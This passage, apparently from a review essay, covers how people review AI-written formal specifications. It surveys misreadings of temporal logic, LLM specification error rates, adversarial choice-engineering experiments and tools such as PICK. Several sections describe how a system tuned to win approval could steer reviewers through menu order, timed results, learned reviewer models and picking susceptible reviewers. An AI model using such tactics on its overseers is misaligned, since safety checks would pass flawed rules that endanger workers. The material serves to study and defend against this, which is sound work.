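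When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out an "always". In candidate B, that mistake would produce this formula:

person in zone → F[0, 2] (speed = 0)

Without the G in front, the formula applies only to the first moment. If nobody is in the zone when the robot starts, the robot satisfies the formula even if it never stops for anyone afterwards.

Readers tended to make the opposite mistake. They more often added an "always" or "eventually" that wasn't in the formula than overlooked one that was. One formula meant that if a red light is on now, it will be on three steps later, but several people, including four of the researchers, read it as a rule for every time the light is on. Readers are thus inclined to correct writers' most common mistake, a missing "always", without noticing. A reviewer who does this with the faulty version of candidate B will approve a rule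 that protects almost nobody.

Students also misunderstood "until". In this logic, "the robot stands still until the person leaves" also means that the person will eventually leave. About half of the 57 students missed this, as did nine of 11 students in a later group who reasoned aloud. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed further groups and again found mistakes, even among experts.

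The error rates in the 2022 study are probably higher than they would be for typical formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already confused an earlier class. But each formula was only a line long, and a longer specification gives a reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer has a 15% chance of misreading each line, independently of the others, the chance of reading all the lines of a ten-line specification correctly is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

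Siu and colleagues reanalysed another part of this study, in which people decided whether a particular sequence of steps satisfied a formula. This is easier than considering every possible sequence, and people did better at it. They were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except one, which involved sequences that violated the formula. That exception fits the bias towards approval, but it is weaker evidence than the capture-the-flag results.

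The names in a formula are part of its presentation, and they can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others on Z, another specification language, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned real-world things. A reviewer who sees a variable called "stopped" may assume it means the robot stays still, even if the formula defines it differently.

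### What ratings can and can't reveal

In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated their own tool of that name, which uses a language model to write specifications for C programs. They asked people to rate specifications rather than testing whether they understood them. The raters were 17 master's and doctoral students who had studied the specification language in a course. They rated specifications for 14 functions from SpecSyn, three other tools and a hand-written reference, and didn't know which source was which.

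On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated how much each specification helped them understand the program and how well it captured the program's intended behaviour. The average ratings were as follows:

| Source | Helps understanding | Captures intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| Hand-written reference | 3.99 | 3.95 |

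The students clearly noticed the poor specifications from AutoSpec and Preguss. Their ratings did not significantly separate SpecGen or SpecSyn from the reference.

The three could still differ in quality. In a separate test on 50 program files, Ma and colleagues used automated proof to compare SpecSyn's output with hand-written references. With its best language model, SpecSyn recovered about 76% of the references' content on average. The gap may have been smaller for the 14 functions in the user study, because Ma and colleagues picked functions that every tool could handle. Even so, a specification can seem complete while lacking an important requirement, as Lahiri's empty-list example showed.

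Ratings can show whether readers find a specification clear and can expose large differences in quality, but they can't show whether readers would catch a flaw. A rating has no right answer, and nobody had planted any flaws. The user reviews that ARIA planned for its specification tools have the same weakness. With only 17 raters, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists.

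### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Recent tests suggest that many candidate specifications are wrong, at least when a language model writes them from a program that contains a bug. A poor reviewer can therefore do more harm than if nearly all the candidates were sound.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 903 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems. They gave each program and the text of its problem to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, did not mention the fault, and asked for a specification that would check the program against the problem. A correct specification should make the verifier reject the program.

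The three models made 2,709 attempts in total, with these results:

- 979 (36%) broke the rules of the specification language.
- 676 (25%) matched the problem and exposed the fault.
- 368 (14%) made the verifier reject the program but did not match the problem.
- 111 (4%) copied the program's faulty behaviour.
- 74 (3%) were too weak to expose the fault.
- 501 (18%) were impossible to classify reliably.

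The 185 specifications that copied the fault or were too weak are the most worrying, because the verifier accepted the faulty program. Suppose a bug in the warehouse robot's code lets it take 2.5 seconds to stop. A model that reads the code may write 2.5 seconds into the specification, and the proof will succeed. Software automatically catches errors in the use of the specification language, and a failed proof gives someone a reason to investigate. When the proof succeeds, the reviewer may be the only one who could notice that the limit should have been 2 seconds.

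Wang and colleagues tried a more elaborate procedure in which the models first worked out the requirements from the problem text alone, then revised the specification using feedback from the verifier and a language model acting as judge. This raised the share of correct specifications only slightly, from 25% to 29%.

These figures probably overstate how often the best current systems fail. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, and developers have since released stronger models. The labels are also approximate, because an automated test assigned most of them, and in a sample its labels agreed only moderately with human judgement.

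Low scores on other tests can overstate how often AI-written specifications are wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write specifications for 164 small programming tasks. A specification passed if a language model could prove that it accepted every correct example and could not prove that it accepted any incorrect one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing specifications for 28% of the tasks. Specifications written and reviewed by human experts scored only slightly higher, as the same model could prove that they accepted the correct examples for only 30%. Many failures may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding proofs rather than flaws in the specifications.

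Yang and colleagues also found that every specification that accepted all the correct examples passed the check on incorrect ones. Overly weak specifications may therefore be rare when the tasks are small and the model works from a correct program.

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figure in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, which tests models on TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon use to check distributed systems. With one prompting style, 25 models with downloadable weights produced specifications that passed an automated checker in 8.6% of 650 attempts. No specification passed with the other three styles, but Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to errors in running the tools. Many of the models were small, and the leading commercial models were tested only with a style affected by those errors. The result matters mainly to organisations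 that run small models on their own computers to keep sensitive designs private.

### Error rates and approval combined

An illustrative calculation shows the combined effect of flawed candidates and a bias towards approval. Of the 1,229 specifications that Wang and colleagues could classify, 553 (45%) were flawed. Suppose that reviewers see 100 candidates, 45 of them flawed, and approve 70% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones. The two approval rates are assumptions, chosen to reflect the bias in the capture-the-flag experiment.

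Reviewers would then approve 38.5 sound candidates and 27 flawed ones on average, so 41% of the approved specifications would be flawed, only 4 percentage points less than before review. If reviewers instead judged both kinds correctly 65% of the time, as in the follow-up experiment, they would approve about 36 sound candidates and 16 flawed ones, and the flawed share would fall to 31%.

The selection rule could easily matter more than the reviewers' bias. Suppose it tends to select short, vague candidates, so that 70 of the 100 shown to reviewers are flawed. Reviewers who approve 70% of sound candidates and 60% of flawed ones would then approve 21 sound candidates and 42 flawed ones, so 67% of the approved specifications would be flawed. If a better AI system and a careful selection rule left only 5 flawed candidates among the 100, about 4% of the approved specifications would be flawed.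 In both cases, the share of flawed specifications barely changes after review because these reviewers approve flawed candidates almost as often as sound ones.

### Labels and order

The label on a specification might also affect how critically people read it. In 2014, Rahul Mohanani and colleagues gave 42 people the same list of desired software features, labeled "requirements" for some and "ideas" for others. Those who saw "requirements" produced designs that were significantly less original. The team later added an experiment with 34 people and reported that designs based on "requirements" were less original but more practical.

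This framing effect was found in people who were designing something, not approving it, but it suggests that the word "requirement" makes people treat a statement as settled. Reviewers are supposed to question a 2-second limit, but they may be less likely to do so when it appears under the heading "safety requirements" than under "suggested limits".

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the order, default or decoys on a menu of formal specifications and measures what human reviewers approve. The closest evidence on order concerns language models. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave models two conflicting specifications and recorded which one their output followed. The specifications appeared as formal notation, formal notation reworded to resemble ordinary language, ordinary language or examples.

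In five of the six pairings of formats, the models followed the second specification close to half the time, and the format mattered much more than the order. The exception was formal notation paired with its reworded version. The models followed neither of these formats much more often than the other, but they tended to follow whichever came second. Ballot order in California likewise mattered most where voters had little other information. If reviewers of specifications behave similarly, order will matter most when they see little difference between the candidate specifications, which is likely to happen often if they can't read the formulas well.

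## Experiments in which a machine chooses what people are shown

Most experiments on order, defaults and wording test an arrangement that a researcher picked in advance. A system tuned to win approval would search through many arrangements for the ones that influence people's choices most. Several teams have built machines that do this kind of search and tested them on people, mostly in tasks far simpler than reviewing a specification. Some of these experiments compared the machine's arrangements with ones designed by hand, which gives an idea of how much a machine gains from having a model of the person choosing.

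### Training against a simulated person

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a machine that they call an adversary. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a small neural network on records of people making a series of choices, until it could predict each person's next choice from the earlier ones and their results. The network is recurrent, which means that it carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.
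2. They froze this simulated person and trained the adversary against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or received at each step, and it earned points when the simulated person's choices served the researchers' goal.
3. They let the trained adversary run the task for new people.

The adversary learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, which would have been far too slow with real people. A company with records of past approvals could train a menu-building system the same way, without testing any bad menus on real reviewers.

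In one task, people chose 100 times between two squares. After each choice, they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary decided before each choice whether each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It was trained to make people prefer one square, the target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the simulated person on data from 484 people and then tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time.

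The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people found. It rewarded the target often at the start and less often once people had settled on it. It placed the other square's rewards in rounds when people were unlikely to choose that square. For example, some people would try the other square once, find nothing and go back to the target in the next round, so the adversary put a reward on the other square in that next round.

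An interface could schedule simulation results in a similar way. Suppose a reviewer comparing candidates A and B for the warehouse robot can open one simulation at a time, and each candidate does well in a quarter of its simulations. The interface could schedule B's good runs for when the reviewer is likely to look at B, and A's good runs for when the reviewer is not looking at A. Each result would be genuine, and an auditor who counted the good runs would find the same number for both candidates.

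### Changing only the order

The adversary had much less control and information in a go/no-go task. People had to press a key when a common shape appeared, which happened in 90% of 350 trials, and not press it when a rare one appeared. The adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, not how many there were, and it received no information about how the person was doing.

People made 9.5 errors on average when the rare shapes came in random order. The 139 people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7, about 23% more. In the data from 770 earlier participants, people made more mistakes on rare shapes later in the task, so the adversary placed more of those shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, probably because people would have become alert to a cluster.

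This task resembles checking specifications for flaws more closely than the study's other tasks do. A reviewer who has approved thirty sound specifications in a row may approve the next one out of habit, much as people kept pressing the key. A system that placed flawed specifications late in a long session could get more of them approved without changing their wording.

The result also shows a weakness in trying to isolate the selection step by denying the menu-building program access to the reviewer's history. This adversary had no such access either, but it had learned from a model of people during training and could then run without that model. Designers who want to keep human models out of the selection step therefore have to check how they trained the program as well as what data it receives.

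### The same model with a different goal

Dezfouli and colleagues also used a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send any amount to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return. The experimenters built the simulated person from the data of 232 people who received random repayments. Adversaries then took the partner's role.

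One adversary learned to earn as much as possible. It returned generous amounts early to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary learned to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it significantly narrowed the gap in games with 155 people. Both learned from the same simulated person, so the difference in how they treated people came from their goals.

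Dezfouli and colleagues simulated people with very simple networks, which had ten units for the squares, eight for the go/no-go task and three for the trust game. A system may therefore need only a crude model of its users to steer them, at least when the tasks are this narrow.

### Formal models against intuition

The task with the two squares came from a competition that comes close to testing how much a model adds. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to submit schedules for placing the rewards, again with 25 on each side. Entrants could rely on psychological intuition ("choice architecture") or on a quantitative model of how people learn ("choice engineering"). Schedules could be static, with every reward fixed in advance, or dynamic, with rewards that could depend on each person's choices.

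Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein simulated a chooser that followed Q-learning, a rule that estimates each option's payoff from experience and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. A simple, intuitive schedule that put all the target option's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's at the end led the chooser to pick the target 55% of the time. A static schedule designed with the correct model of the chooser achieved 64%, and a dynamic one 70%. But schedules designed for a different model of learning achieved only 53% and 52%.

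Dezfouli and colleagues also found that an adversary trained on the wrong model of the player is of little use. Their adversary for human players got the simulated person to choose the target 76% of the time, while one trained on Q-learning got the same simulated person to choose it only 58% of the time.

The gap between schedules based on models and those based on intuition narrowed when the competition tested the entries on 3,521 people. According to Hebrew University's statement *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule came from a model called CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice and following recent trends.

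*Behind RaCaS*, a rival team's account, suggests a much smaller victory. It reports that the team's best static schedule, designed by intuition, led people to choose the target about 64% of the time and did not differ significantly from the winner. The winner, which was the best formal model, probably scored about 65%, judging from how far it fell behind the same team's dynamic entries, so its lead over the best intuitive schedule was only about one percentage point. Both accounts could be right if the university was comparing the winner with intuitive schedules as a group.

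The same team did better still with a dynamic algorithm, RaCaS, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Colleagues who tried the team's static schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the team designed RaCaS to give people a pattern to discover. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and finally every fifth. If someone tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than under any other entry in either track.

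The results with human participants can be set side by side:

| Schedule | Basis | Reacts to each person | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | Network trained on human choices | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | Designers' intuition | Yes | 69.8% |
| Winner of the static track | CATIE model | No | About 65% |
| Best static schedule from the RaCaS team | Designers' intuition | No | About 64% |

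Reacting to each person seems to have added about five percentage points, and replacing intuition with a formal model at most about one. The comparison is rough because Dezfouli and colleagues ran a separate experiment and RaCaS also used a new idea about patterns. But it suggests that a system that tracks reviewers' reactions poses a greater risk to them than one with a sophisticated theory of psychology.

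The designers of RaCaS also used a model of people: their own intuition, which they refined by trying it on colleagues. A machine's main advantage may be that it doesn't need a new idea for each task. Dezfouli and colleagues applied one method to three different tasks and found a tactic that worked in each, while RaCaS depends on an observation about one kind of repeated choice. A system that builds menus for many kinds of specification could benefit from that flexibility.

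Steering cost the participants money. Under RaCaS, they earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than if they had chosen at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28. The others missed rewards on the side they had stopped checking because they stuck to the pattern.

### Looking for signs of steering

An auditor might be able to detect such an adversary from people's behaviour. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 reanalysis of the squares and go/no-go tasks, George, Iyer and colleagues replaced the simulated person with a network of four units, small enough to analyse mathematically. They looked for its fixed points, the levels at which a person's preference would settle if the same event kept repeating.

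With the squares, the fixed point for repeated choices without a reward moved from −0.24 log-odds under ordinary schedules to +1.11 under the adversary, which corresponds to choosing a given square about 44% and 75% of the time. People who kept getting nothing drifted slightly away from the square under ordinary schedules but kept choosing it under the adversary. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes how people respond to events in general, rather than pushing each choice separately.

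They propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's records and flag anyone whose fixed point lies outside the normal range. This could work for a programmer who accepts or rejects hundreds of suggestions a day. It would be hard to apply to someone who approves two specifications a month, because that is too few decisions to estimate a fixed point.

The method could also help an attacker. George and colleagues found that a person's fixed point before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be to it (a correlation of −0.60). The roughly 36% of people who resisted the adversary had started out close to indifferent between the options. An auditor could use the fixed point to protect vulnerable reviewers, but a company seeking quick approvals could use it to choose who reviews a doubtful specification. The audit requires a model of each reviewer, so whoever runs it should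 probably keep that model away from the system that builds the menus.

### Selecting text by predicted approval

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a benign system that chooses what to show people by predicting what they will endorse. It helps groups find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

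*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph of opinion. A language model uses these paragraphs to write many candidate statements for the group. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the members the predicted winner or the top few. The members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner. The machine then produces revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

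In the terms used for specifications, the first model writes a pool of candidates and the simulated election selects among them by predicted approval, so the system is openly optimising for its readers' approval.

In an experiment with 439 participants in 75 groups, one randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The mediators were trained amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

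Predicting rankings was important to this success. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that when the team removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. They also report that the reward model, trained on people's actual rankings, did better than a much larger and newer general-purpose language model without that training. General knowledge of people was apparently not enough, and data on what these kinds of reader had preferred made a difference. In the terms of the competition, a learned human model beat a substitute that had not been trained on rankings.

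However, the machine was trained to write statements that people would endorse, so high endorsement is weak evidence of other qualities. A separate group of 155 raters provides a more independent test. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

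### What kept the Habermas Machine benign

Several features protected the participants. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements, the topics had been vetted to reduce the risk of harm, and they had real votes and could criticise the result. In an experiment with 245 people, participants preferred statements from a version of the machine that had received their criticisms to statements from one that had not, so their reactions contained information that the predictions had missed.

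Criticism also increased the weight of minority opinions. People who held the minority view made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 0.36. The measure was based on each text's position in a language model's internal space.

Under the voting rule, near-identical candidates don't split the vote, so a candidate gains or loses nothing when the pool contains many copies of it. This property would suit specifications too. In the pool dominated by variants of B, such a rule would treat the variants much like a single candidate, although it would still rely on predicted preferences.

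Participants' opinions also changed. After deliberating through the machine, groups were on average about eight percentage points closer to agreement, while people who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%.

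Such shifts could come from good deliberation or from a slant in the text. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the statements they saw leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. That is reassuring, but this check only counts how many statements lean each way, so it might miss a statement that gives both sides equal space while making a better case for one.

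### Objections to aiming for agreement

Critics have questioned whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. The same paper cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection to consensus, arguing that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it.

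This reply is weaker for a specification. A statement can record that some people want the robot to stop within 0.5 seconds and others would accept 2 seconds, but the verifier needs a single limit. The candidate with the broadest predicted support might be a vague one that each reader interprets differently. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements.

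Another objection is that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences about the candidates instead of asking for them (*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, 2025). If the model misjudges someone's preferences, a statement that person would have ranked first may never reach the vote. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could mainly affect people who express themselves less clearly or who write in non-standard English. In a warehouse, the model might interpret a safety engineer's careful paragraph correctly but misread a floor worker's two lines.

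They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about themselves, and having the system ask questions when its predictions are uncertain. Both ideas would suit a specification tool that already contains a model of the reviewer. A floor worker could see that the system predicts they will prefer fewer false stops to shorter stopping times, and object. But the corrections would also make the model more accurate, which helps only if the model's purpose is acceptable.

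Later work may move people further from the decision. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. It notes that systems like the Habermas Machine save the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Delegation would save participants' time too, but in a review of specifications it would replace the reviewer's approval with a prediction of it, leaving no actual reaction from the reviewer to correct the prediction.

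### Advice and conversation

The wording of a machine's advice can also steer people's decisions. Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read about mental health emergencies and decided whether to call for medical help or the police. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When they received instructions from a deliberately biased model, both groups chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased.

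The experiment suggests a precaution for menus, which is to replace "recommended: candidate B" with an observation, such as "candidate B lets the robot travel up to 4 metres before it stops", and leave the judgement to the reviewer. Somebody would still choose which observations to display, but the menu would no longer include the instruction, which carried the bias into people's decisions in the experiment.

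A machine has more opportunities to influence people when it can converse with them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), by Sabour and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Those who talked to a manipulative agent were significantly more likely than those who talked to a neutral one to shift their preferences towards harmful options and away from the best ones. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following bad advice. The trial is most relevant to tools that let reviewers ask an assistant to explain the candidates, since an assistant that gains from approval could influence reviewers through its answers even if the menu is fair.

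### From coloured squares to specifications

The largest measured shifts came from tasks in which people chose between two squares that differed only in their rewards, so they had no knowledge or convictions that could limit the effect. A safety engineer with firm views about delay is in a very different position, but a reviewer who can't tell what two formulas mean is more like these participants.

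Feedback is another difference. The adversary and RaCaS worked by deciding what happened after each of 100 quick choices. Approving a specification may have no visible result for years, so a menu-building system can't reward a reviewer in the same way. It could do something similar only where the tool provides quick results, for example by running simulations or reporting whether a proof succeeded.

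The amount of data also matters. The simulated person in the squares experiment was based on about 48,000 choices by 484 people. A company with 20 reviewers who each approve two specifications a week would collect roughly 2,000 approvals a year, so matching that number would take 24 years. Each review would also involve different text, which makes the records harder to learn from. Popular coding tools can gather reactions far faster, and a language model has already learned a good deal about people before it is given any approvals. But the Habermas Machine's reward model did better than a larger language model because it had learned from actual rankings, so a shortage of approval records could still limit how precisely a system can fit menus to reviewers.

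The Habermas Machine experiment is the closest in form to specification approval, since its participants read text, chose among candidates and could object. But a political statement has no hidden flaw that a verifier would later carry into a machine. A group's endorsement is a large part of what makes a statement of its members' views good. Everyone in the warehouse could endorse a formula that lets the robot stop for an instant and drive on, and still get hurt. A model that predicted their endorsement perfectly would rank that formula highly, because it would have learned to make the same mistake.

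## Experiments on choosing through distinguishing examples

A reviewer who approves the momentary-stop formula after reading it might well reject it after seeing a run in which the robot halts for an instant and then drives on towards someone. The reviewer can judge that run without knowing temporal logic. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK on this idea and presented it in 2026 in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. PICK's users judge concrete cases that some candidates allow and others forbid, rather than choosing from a list of formulas. The software then works out which candidate fits their answers.

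### How PICK narrows the candidates

1. The user describes in ordinary language what they want, and a language model writes several candidates, usually about four.
2. PICK groups candidates that mean the same thing, so that two versions of one rule count as one.
3. PICK draws two cases, where possible from the differences between the remaining candidates. For candidates A and B, these are the cases that A allows and B forbids, and those that B allows and A forbids.
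4. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it "unsure".
5. PICK applies each answer to all the candidates. An accepted case gives an upvote to every candidate that allows it and a downvote to every candidate that forbids it. A rejected case gives a downvote to every candidate that allows it but no upvotes to the others, so a candidate can't win just because the user disliked its rivals. "Unsure" changes nothing.
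6. PICK drops any candidate with two downvotes. It stops when one candidate with enough upvotes is left, or when none is.

Prasad and colleagues show a run in which someone wants a regular expression for Unix file paths. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of text strings. The language model wrote four candidates, R1 to R4, and the user's answers gave them these votes:

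| Round | Case | Answer | Upvote for | Downvote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | /a/a | Accept | R1 and R4 | R2 and R3 |
| 1 | ../a/ | Accept | R2 and R4 | R1 and R3 |
| 2 | /a | Accept | R1 and R4 | R2 and R3 |
| 2 | // | Reject | none | R1 |

R3 is eliminated because it forbids both paths in the first round. Accepting "/a" then eliminates R2. Rejecting "//" eliminates R1, the only candidate that allows it, so R4 wins after four answers.

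The threshold of two downvotes protects users from their own mistakes. In early trials, one downvote was enough to eliminate a candidate, and many participants eliminated all of them. This happened noticeably less often after Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to two. Every misjudged case gives the right candidate a downvote. By a rough calculation, if someone misjudges one case in ten, independently of the others, the right candidate survives eight answers 43% of the time with a threshold of one and 81% of the time with a threshold of two. Over 16 answers, the second figure falls to 51%, so long sessions remain risky.

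If a run eliminates every candidate, the user may have made a mistake, the language model may never have written a correct candidate, or the user's wishes may have been inconsistent. Users can review and change their answers. They can also reword the description, and PICK then applies their earlier answers to the new candidates.

### The regex study

Prasad and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and accepted only people with programming experience who had at least seen regexes before. Three groups of 50 worked through the same four problems. The control group saw a plain list of four candidates for each problem and could choose one, answer that none was correct, or say they were unsure. The other two groups used PICK, one with the list of candidates visible and one without it.

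| Problem | Plain list | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times in 24-hour format | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Both PICK groups did significantly better than the control group on the a/b words and the dates (p < 0.001). On the times, only the group with the hidden list did significantly better (p = 0.024), and that result would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Neither PICK group differed significantly from the control group on variable names. Hiding the list made no significant difference on any problem, although most participants in both PICK groups thought that seeing it was, or would be, useful.

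The a/b problem shows what people miss when they read formulas. Nineteen of the 50 people in the control group chose a pattern that matches only words of even length. The pattern looks right until someone tries a three-letter word. Experience didn't help much. None of the 13 people in the control group who said they regularly used regexes got both this problem and the dates problem right.

### When no candidate is right

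The dates problem is the most relevant to safety because all four candidates were wrong, and an AI system may also fail to write any correct specification. Participants wanted a pattern for valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy. The first candidate required two-digit years. The second did not allow 31 days in any month, and the third gave January 30 days and April 31. The fourth accepted any digits, including a month numbered 99.

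Only 13 of the 50 people with the plain list (26%) answered that none was correct, although that was one of the options. Nineteen chose the third candidate, seven the second and six the first, and five were unsure. With PICK, 70% of those who could see the list eliminated all four candidates, as did 66% of those who couldn't. A few cases are enough to eliminate all four, since accepting 01/31/2024 and 03/31/2024 eliminates the first three and rejecting 13/01/2024 and 99/99/2024 eliminates the fourth.

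Part of this gain may be spurious, because careless users also tend to eliminate everything, which counted as the right answer on this problem. But it counted as wrong on the other three problems, and 84% of the group with the hidden list got the times right. So at most 16% of that group can have been eliminating everything regardless of the problem, which is far too few to explain a score of 66%.

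PICK worked here because the four candidates were wrong in different ways. If they had all been identical and wrong only about 29 February, PICK would have had no differences to draw cases from. It would have treated them as one candidate and shown some strings which that candidate accepts and some which it rejects, and these would probably not have included a leap day.

### Access rules and temporal logic

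A second study used access-control policies, which define who may do what to which resource. One policy covered a university gradebook, where a teaching assistant may also be a student. For each of three problems, participants had one correct policy and three altered ones: one permitted too much, one permitted too little, and one did some of both. The study again had three groups of 50.

| Problem | Plain list | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
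|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did significantly better on the accounting policy. On the gradebook, only the group with the visible list did (p = 0.043, compared with 0.070 for the hidden list), and on the servers neither did. The PICK groups did better in all six comparisons, and with 50 people per group the study could easily have missed a real difference of 14 points. After a correction for the six comparisons, only the accounting result with the hidden list remains significant.

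Prasad and colleagues also noticed that each PICK group was two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every policy. They hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test it. If the pattern is real, PICK replaces some wrong approvals with no approval at all. That trade-off is usually good for a safety rule, because a policy that permits too much may go unnoticed for years, while an empty result prompts the user to try again. It is worse if rejecting every policy leaves a dangerous fallback in force.

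In their temporal logic experiment, Prasad and colleagues had no control group of their own. They compared 50 online participants, who did not need to know the logic, with trained people from the two earlier studies of misconceptions by Greenman and colleagues. The online participants never saw a formula. They watched coloured lights go on and off in short sequences and judged whether each sequence fitted a description, such as "the red light is on exactly once". The trained people had written the candidate formulas, including the mistaken ones, so the errors were realistic.

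Over three problems, the novices reached the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained groups. Most of that lead comes from the problem about a single red light, on which the novices' odds of success were about six times as high. The *Artifact* that Prasad and colleagues (2026) released with the paper gives figures for each problem, and these are more mixed. On a problem about a light that goes off for good, the novices did slightly but not significantly better. On a third, in which a blue light must follow every red one, their odds of success were about half those of one trained group and two thirds those of the other, though neither difference was significant (p = 0.07 and 0.39).

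This comparison is weaker evidence for PICK than the first two studies, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices only had to judge sequences and their pool always contained a correct formula. It does show that people can choose sensibly among formulas they can't read. The effort was also moderate, as participants who reached the right formula needed a median of 8 answers with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine.

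### Tests and query results as questions

Programmers can judge a test in much the same way. Lahiri reviews TiCoder, a system he helped develop. A language model writes candidate programs and small tests, and the user says whether each test matches what they want. Someone who asks for "the shared elements from two lists" might see a test in which the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] produce [2, 2]. If they reject the test, they probably want each shared element only once, and TiCoder drops the programs that keep duplicates.

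TiCoder prefers tests that split the candidates evenly, so that either answer removes many of them. Its score for a test is the size of the smaller group (those that pass or those that fail) divided by the size of the larger one. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give an example in which this goes wrong. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed a test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The score of 8/11, or 0.73, was the highest of any test, but a person asked about this test couldn't have answered, because it used an empty list, which the function wasn't supposed to handle.

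Fifteen programmers from industry and universities took part in the user study. Each solved three problems with three different assistants. One assistant listed five candidate programs, one of them correct, in random order. Another first showed two tests and asked whether they should pass. The third also used two tests but made the programmer supply the expected output. Programmers were right 40% of the time with the plain list, 84% with the yes-or-no tests and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was significant. Both versions with tests significantly reduced reported mental effort, and neither had a significant effect on the time taken.

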